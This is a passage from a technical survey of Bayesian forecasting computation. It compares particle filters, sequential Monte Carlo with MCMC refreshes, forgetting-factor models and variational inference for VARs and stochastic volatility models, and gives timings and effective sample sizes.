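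One new observation rarely reduces the effective sample size much. In the AR(1) example with a posterior variance of 0.004 and a last value of 3, an outcome one point from the forecast leaves an effective sample size of 97% of the draws, and an outcome three points away leaves 75%. The losses accumulate as the posterior narrows and moves away from the old draws. The next table gives the percentage of draws that remains effective if the posterior is normal and the new data are as surprising as the model expects on average.

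| New data, relative to the old | 3 parameters | 10 parameters | 39 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 91% | 68% |
| 10% | 77% | 42% | 3% |
| 100% | 24% | 0.8% | practically none |

Reweighting works for months of daily data in a small volatility model, but only for a few quarters in a VAR with 39 coefficients.

To test forecasts on past data, a forecaster can instead run one chain on the whole series and reweight its draws to each earlier date. Gustafsson and Villani (2025), in *Variational inference for steady-state BVARs*, note that this needs careful monitoring of the weights and that researchers rarely do it. A posterior's standard deviation shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observations, so the full-sample posterior is too narrow a proposal for dates in the first half of the sample, and the weights for those dates have infinite variance.

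Refitting only occasionally is simpler. A forecaster who refits every 20 days runs 25 chains instead of 500, which cuts the computing time from 13.5 hours to 40 minutes. Twenty more days add only 2% to a series of 946, so a parameter estimate typically moves by about 0.14 posterior standard deviations between refits. The method does worst when the parameters change, because the forecaster keeps using the old values until the next refit. Volatility can double within days, so the forecaster must still update the hidden state daily, which requires a filter if the model is non-linear.

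### Particle filters with fixed parameters

Neil Gordon, David Salmond and Adrian Smith published the standard particle filter in 1993. It represents the distribution of today's hidden state by a large number of simulated values, called particles, and holds the parameters fixed at an estimate. Each new date takes four steps:

1. **Propagate.** For each particle, draw tomorrow's state from the transition equation.
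2. **Forecast.** Average the density of the next observation over the particles.
3. **Weight.** When the observation arrives, give each particle a weight proportional to the density of that observation given the particle's state.
4. **Resample.** Draw a new set of particles with replacement, with probabilities proportional to the weights.

Suppose three particles for the sterling rate imply daily standard deviations of 0.45%, 0.65% and 0.95%, and the rate then moves by 1.5%. Their weights become 2%, 26% and 72%, so resampling mostly copies the high-volatility particle.

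The work a particle filter does per date doesn't depend on the length of the series. Kim and colleagues used 2,500 particles for the sterling data and got similar results with 1,000, but smaller numbers gave important biases. Filtering 500 days with 2,500 particles takes 1.25 million particle moves, whereas refitting the model 500 times takes about 1.2 billion draws of daily volatilities.

The standard filter proposes states without using the new observation, which Johannes and Polson (2006), in *Exact Particle Filtering and Parameter Learning*, describe as simulating "blindly". This hardly matters on an ordinary day, but if the return is five times its typical size, few particles have a high enough volatility to explain it, and the effective sample size falls to about 5% of the particles. Michael Pitt and Neil Shephard's auxiliary particle filter of 1999 reduces the loss by first selecting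 the particles likely to fit the new observation and then propagating those. Kim and colleagues used a special case of this idea.

With fixed parameters, the filter leaves parameter uncertainty out of the forecast. Kim and colleagues estimated the parameters from the whole series, which suited their purpose of checking the model's fit. In a forecasting test, doing the same would let later returns influence the early forecasts.

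### Why particles run out of parameter values

Giving each particle its own parameter values and using the weights to select the good ones fails because the parameters never change. Hidden states receive new shocks at every date, but resampling can only copy or delete parameter values. Even if every particle predicts equally well, drawing 10,000 particles with replacement leaves about 63% of the original values after one round and only about 40 distinct values after 500 rounds. The number falls faster when the data are informative.

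Genshiro Kitagawa in 1998, and Jane Liu and Mike West in 2001, added small artificial movements to the parameters. Bognanni and Zito say this lessens the problem, but they object that it changes the model and needs careful tuning for each application.

Geir Storvik and Paul Fearnhead each proposed a neater remedy in 2002. In many models, the posterior of the parameters given a path of states depends on only a few running totals. In the drifting-level model, for example, the posterior of the drift variance depends on the number of drift shocks and the sum of their squares. The program stores these totals for each particle and uses them to draw new parameter values at every date. Johannes and Polson combined this method with a filter that resamples particles before propagating them. They found that the combination could estimate all the parameters of a stochastic volatility model on both simulated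 data and stock index returns.

The collapse still affects the totals, because each total summarises a particle's whole past and resampling copies it along with the particle. After 500 rounds, 10,000 particles contain only a few dozen versions of the early history. Johannes and Polson recommend using more particles for longer series because approximation errors accumulate. But if the number of particles grows in proportion to the length of the series, total computation again grows with the square of that length. Johannes and Polson also report that Storvik's algorithm had difficulty with outliers in an autoregressive model.

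### Refreshing the particles with MCMC

A more reliable solution uses MCMC within the particle method. The program reweights its particles at each date. When the effective sample size falls below a threshold, often half the number of particles, it resamples and applies a few MCMC sweeps to each particle. The sweeps replace the copies created by resampling with distinct values and leave the current posterior unchanged.

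These sweeps pass through all the data so far, so each refresh takes longer than the last, but refreshes also become rarer. By the calculation behind the table of effective sample sizes, a three-parameter model needs a refresh each time the data grow by about a third, and a ten-parameter model each time they grow by 8%. If the program can compute the likelihood, total work therefore grows roughly in proportion to the length of the series.

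Bognanni and Zito built such a sampler for a VAR with seven US quarterly series, four lags and changing volatility. Each of 10,000 particles holds a path of hidden states. The particles don't store the VAR coefficients because the program averages over them with an exact formula. When a new quarter arrives, the program extends each path, reweights it, resamples if necessary and applies 5 or 25 Gibbs sweeps. The table compares the 25-sweep version, run on 96 virtual processors rented from Amazon, with a single Gibbs chain of 105,000 sweeps.

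| Task | Sequential sampler | Gibbs sampler alone |
|---|---|---|
| Add the latest quarter to an existing fit | 9.5 minutes | 2.9 hours |
| Fit all 217 quarters once | 18 hours | 2.9 hours |
| Fit at every quarter | 18 hours | 12 days |

Bognanni and Zito stress that the sequential sampler is about six times slower for a single fit. It is about 16 times faster when a forecaster needs every intermediate fit, and its estimates usually varied least across ten repeated runs.

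Much of the gain comes from the 96 processors. A forecaster could instead run 96 independent Gibbs chains on the same machine, each with the long chain's 5,000 burn-in sweeps and an equal share of its other 100,000. Each chain would need about 6,000 sweeps, which would take about 10 minutes if the chains don't slow one another down, as fast as the sequential update. The comparison with a single chain therefore exaggerates the sequential update's advantage for a forecaster who already has the hardware. Few forecasters could use either approach for most of the 1990s.

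### Forgetting factors instead of simulation

Forecasters could also choose a model that needs no simulation. The dynamic linear models of the 1980s had used discount factors to avoid estimating how fast the hidden state drifts, and economists later revived this approach for large systems. Cubadda, Grassi and Guardabascio (2024), in *The Time-Varying Multivariate Autoregressive Index Model*, credit Gary Koop and Dimitris Korobilis with an efficient version for VARs with drifting coefficients and volatility.

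The Kalman filter normally adds a drift variance to yesterday's uncertainty about the coefficients. With a forgetting factor, it divides yesterday's uncertainty by a number $\lambda$ slightly below 1, so a single number replaces a large matrix of unknown drift variances. With $\lambda=0.99$ and quarterly data, an observation from five years ago has 82% of the weight of the newest one. An exponentially weighted average tracks the covariance matrix of the shocks:

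$$\hat H_t=\kappa\hat H_{t-1}+(1-\kappa)\,\hat e_t\hat e_t' ,$$

where $\hat e_t$ is the vector of residuals. With $\kappa=0.96$, a shock loses half its weight in 17 periods.

One pass through the series gives a forecast for every date, so it is practical to run many versions of a model with different settings and average their forecasts. Adrian Raftery and co-authors proposed a rule in 2010 that raises each model's probability to a power $\alpha$ just below 1 before each forecast, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With $\alpha=0.95$, probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 become 0.89 and 0.11. This small shift towards equal probabilities lets a model with a low probability recover when conditions change.

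This approach measures uncertainty more crudely. The forecaster picks the factors or chooses them from a short list, and the weighted average gives a single value for today's volatility instead of a distribution. A forecast from one such model therefore has thinner tails than a stochastic volatility forecast. Cubadda and colleagues, who add a step for estimating common components, acknowledge that their estimator's theoretical properties are hard to establish, but they think its speed more than makes up for this. Their method did well against competing methods in a test on 25 US series, with forecasts from 1972 to 2023. It is reasonable to accept these drawbacks for the sake of speed when updating forecasts for dozens of series, and MCMC remains useful for checking a smaller version of the model.

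### Software and the record of use

Until the early 1990s, a forecaster who wanted a Gibbs sampler had to derive the conditional distributions and write the program. David Spiegelhalter began developing BUGS (Bayesian inference using Gibbs sampling) in Cambridge in 1989, and his group released it as free software in 1991. The user describes the model, and the program works out the conditional distributions and samples from them. BUGS let people who could not write a sampler use MCMC, but it mostly updated unknowns one at a time, which is slow when the hidden state is persistent.

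Faster samplers for time series were written as specialized programs. Kim and colleagues wrote theirs in C++, linked it to the matrix language Ox, and offered software over the internet. A forecaster with a slightly different model had to adapt the code or start from scratch. Shared code could also spread errors, as happened with Primiceri's VAR.

Publication counts are the best available measure of how far these methods spread. Basturk, Cakmakli and colleagues (2014), in *On the Rise of Bayesian Econometrics after Cowles Foundation Monographs 10, 14*, identified 999 Bayesian papers in ten journals from 1978 to March 2014 and calculated the share of pages they filled. The share rose in most of the journals from the early 1990s, which Basturk and colleagues attribute to advances in computing. The growth was concentrated in journals that mix theory with applications, such as the *Journal of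 Applied Econometrics* and *Marketing Science*. In *Econometrica* and four other journals, the average share stayed below 3%.

The timing fits the computing explanation but doesn't prove it. The count includes Bayesian papers that used no MCMC and made no forecasts. Special issues also distort the counts for single years. In 1984, for example, before MCMC reached the field, four papers filled 45% of *Econometric Reviews*.

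Citation counts show a similar pattern. By April 2014, four of the papers had more than 1,000 citations: the stochastic volatility articles by Kim and colleagues (1,459) and by Jacquier, Polson and Rossi (1,347), Geweke's 1989 article on importance sampling, and a 1984 article on forecasting with VARs. Citations don't always reflect use, however. Broto and Ruiz noted that researchers seldom applied the Jacquier sampler.

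### Where standard MCMC ran out

Martin and colleagues identify three kinds of forecasting problem that defeat the MCMC methods of the 1990s.

Both the Metropolis–Hastings ratio and the Gibbs conditionals require the program to evaluate the model's density. Some models are easy to simulate but have no usable formula for that density, including many continuous-time models of asset prices and some equilibrium models of the economy. Particle MCMC handles many of these cases. The program proposes new parameter values, runs a particle filter to estimate their likelihood, and uses the estimate in the acceptance rule. Fearnhead and Sherlock explain that the chain still targets the exact posterior if the estimate is unbiased and the program keeps the estimate for the current values until it accepts a new proposal. This takes a lot of computation, since each proposal requires nearly a million particle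 moves with 1,000 particles and 946 dates. When even a particle filter is impossible, the forecaster has to use an approximation such as approximate Bayesian computation.

When a model has too many unknowns, a chain converges in principle but may explore the posterior too slowly to be useful. Even the seven-variable VAR of Bognanni and Zito has 6,104 hidden quantities. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo addresses this by using the slope of the posterior density to make longer moves that the sampler still accepts. Variational methods are another option, but they give up exactness.

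MCMC is slow on a long series because each sweep has to visit every observation. Ten years of one-minute share returns contain about 980,000 observations, and a single fit of 2,500 sweeps would take 28 hours at the speed of Kim and colleagues' machine. Some later samplers avoid the full pass by estimating the likelihood from a subsample of the data.

### MCMC beside its rivals in 2025 and 2026

MCMC is still the usual way to compute an exact Bayesian answer. *Theory and computation for structured variational inference* (2025), which develops a competing approach, calls it "a standard workhorse in Bayesian computation". Researchers are still making it faster. In *Bayesian inference, on-line forecasting and model choice for large VAR models* (2026), Chopin, Fulop and colleagues rewrote the VAR with stochastic volatility so that the volatility paths of different series are independent given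 the other unknowns, and drew each path with a particle method. On 15 monthly US series, their sampler produced about 14 times as many effective draws per second for the VAR coefficients, and 3.4 times as many for the volatilities, as the corrected algorithm of Carriero and co-authors. It also doesn't need the seven-component mixture approximation.

Whether a model is practical still depends on the algorithm. *Large Bayesian VARs for Binary, Censored and Count Variables* (2025) timed several samplers on simulated data. With 20 series and 100 dates, the fastest took at most a minute and a half for 2,000 sweeps, while others failed to finish within an hour.

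Variational methods have their clearest advantage when a model must be refitted repeatedly. Gustafsson and Villani applied one to the steady-state VAR, which places a prior on long-run averages, using seven US series. Calculating log scores required 188 refits, which took 226 seconds with the variational method and more than 40,000 seconds with Gibbs sampling. Each variational fit starts from the previous date's solution, so it needs only a few iterations. The two methods produced nearly identical forecast distributions.

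The ratio of about 180 is for Gibbs runs of 100,000 sweeps per date. With 10,000 sweeps, it would be about 18. A weakness of the approximation is that it treats the lag coefficients, long-run averages and shock covariances as independent. In a simulated series close to a random walk, with a vague prior on the averages, it severely understated the uncertainty about the averages, and its forecast intervals were too narrow at long horizons. Informative priors, which central banks normally use with this model, removed the problem. The method assumes constant shock variances, and Gustafsson and Villani leave stochastic volatility to later work.

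Evidence from outside time series is consistent with this. *Variational Inference for Fully Bayesian Hierarchical Linear Models* (2025) found that variational methods cut computing time by a factor of ten or more with negligible loss of accuracy, but confirmed the known limitation of treating parameters as independent.

Chopin and colleagues also built a sequential sampler that gives each set of parameter values its own particle filter and refreshes the sets with their MCMC algorithm. In a single pass through the data, it produces the predictive density at every date and the marginal likelihood for comparing models, which forecasters in the 1990s had no method for doing. They ran it on six series, compared with 15 for their ordinary MCMC, and started it from an MCMC fit to the first 236 months because the weights would otherwise have collapsed almost at once. The time for each refresh still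 grows with the length of the series.

Methods that aim to use a fixed amount of computation per observation are less mature. *Online Rolling Controlled Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) presents proof-of-concept results on small models, including stochastic volatility. *Efficient Online Variational Estimation via Monte Carlo Sampling* (2026) gives an online variational algorithm with theoretical support, but leaves the error analysis of its Monte Carlo version to future work.
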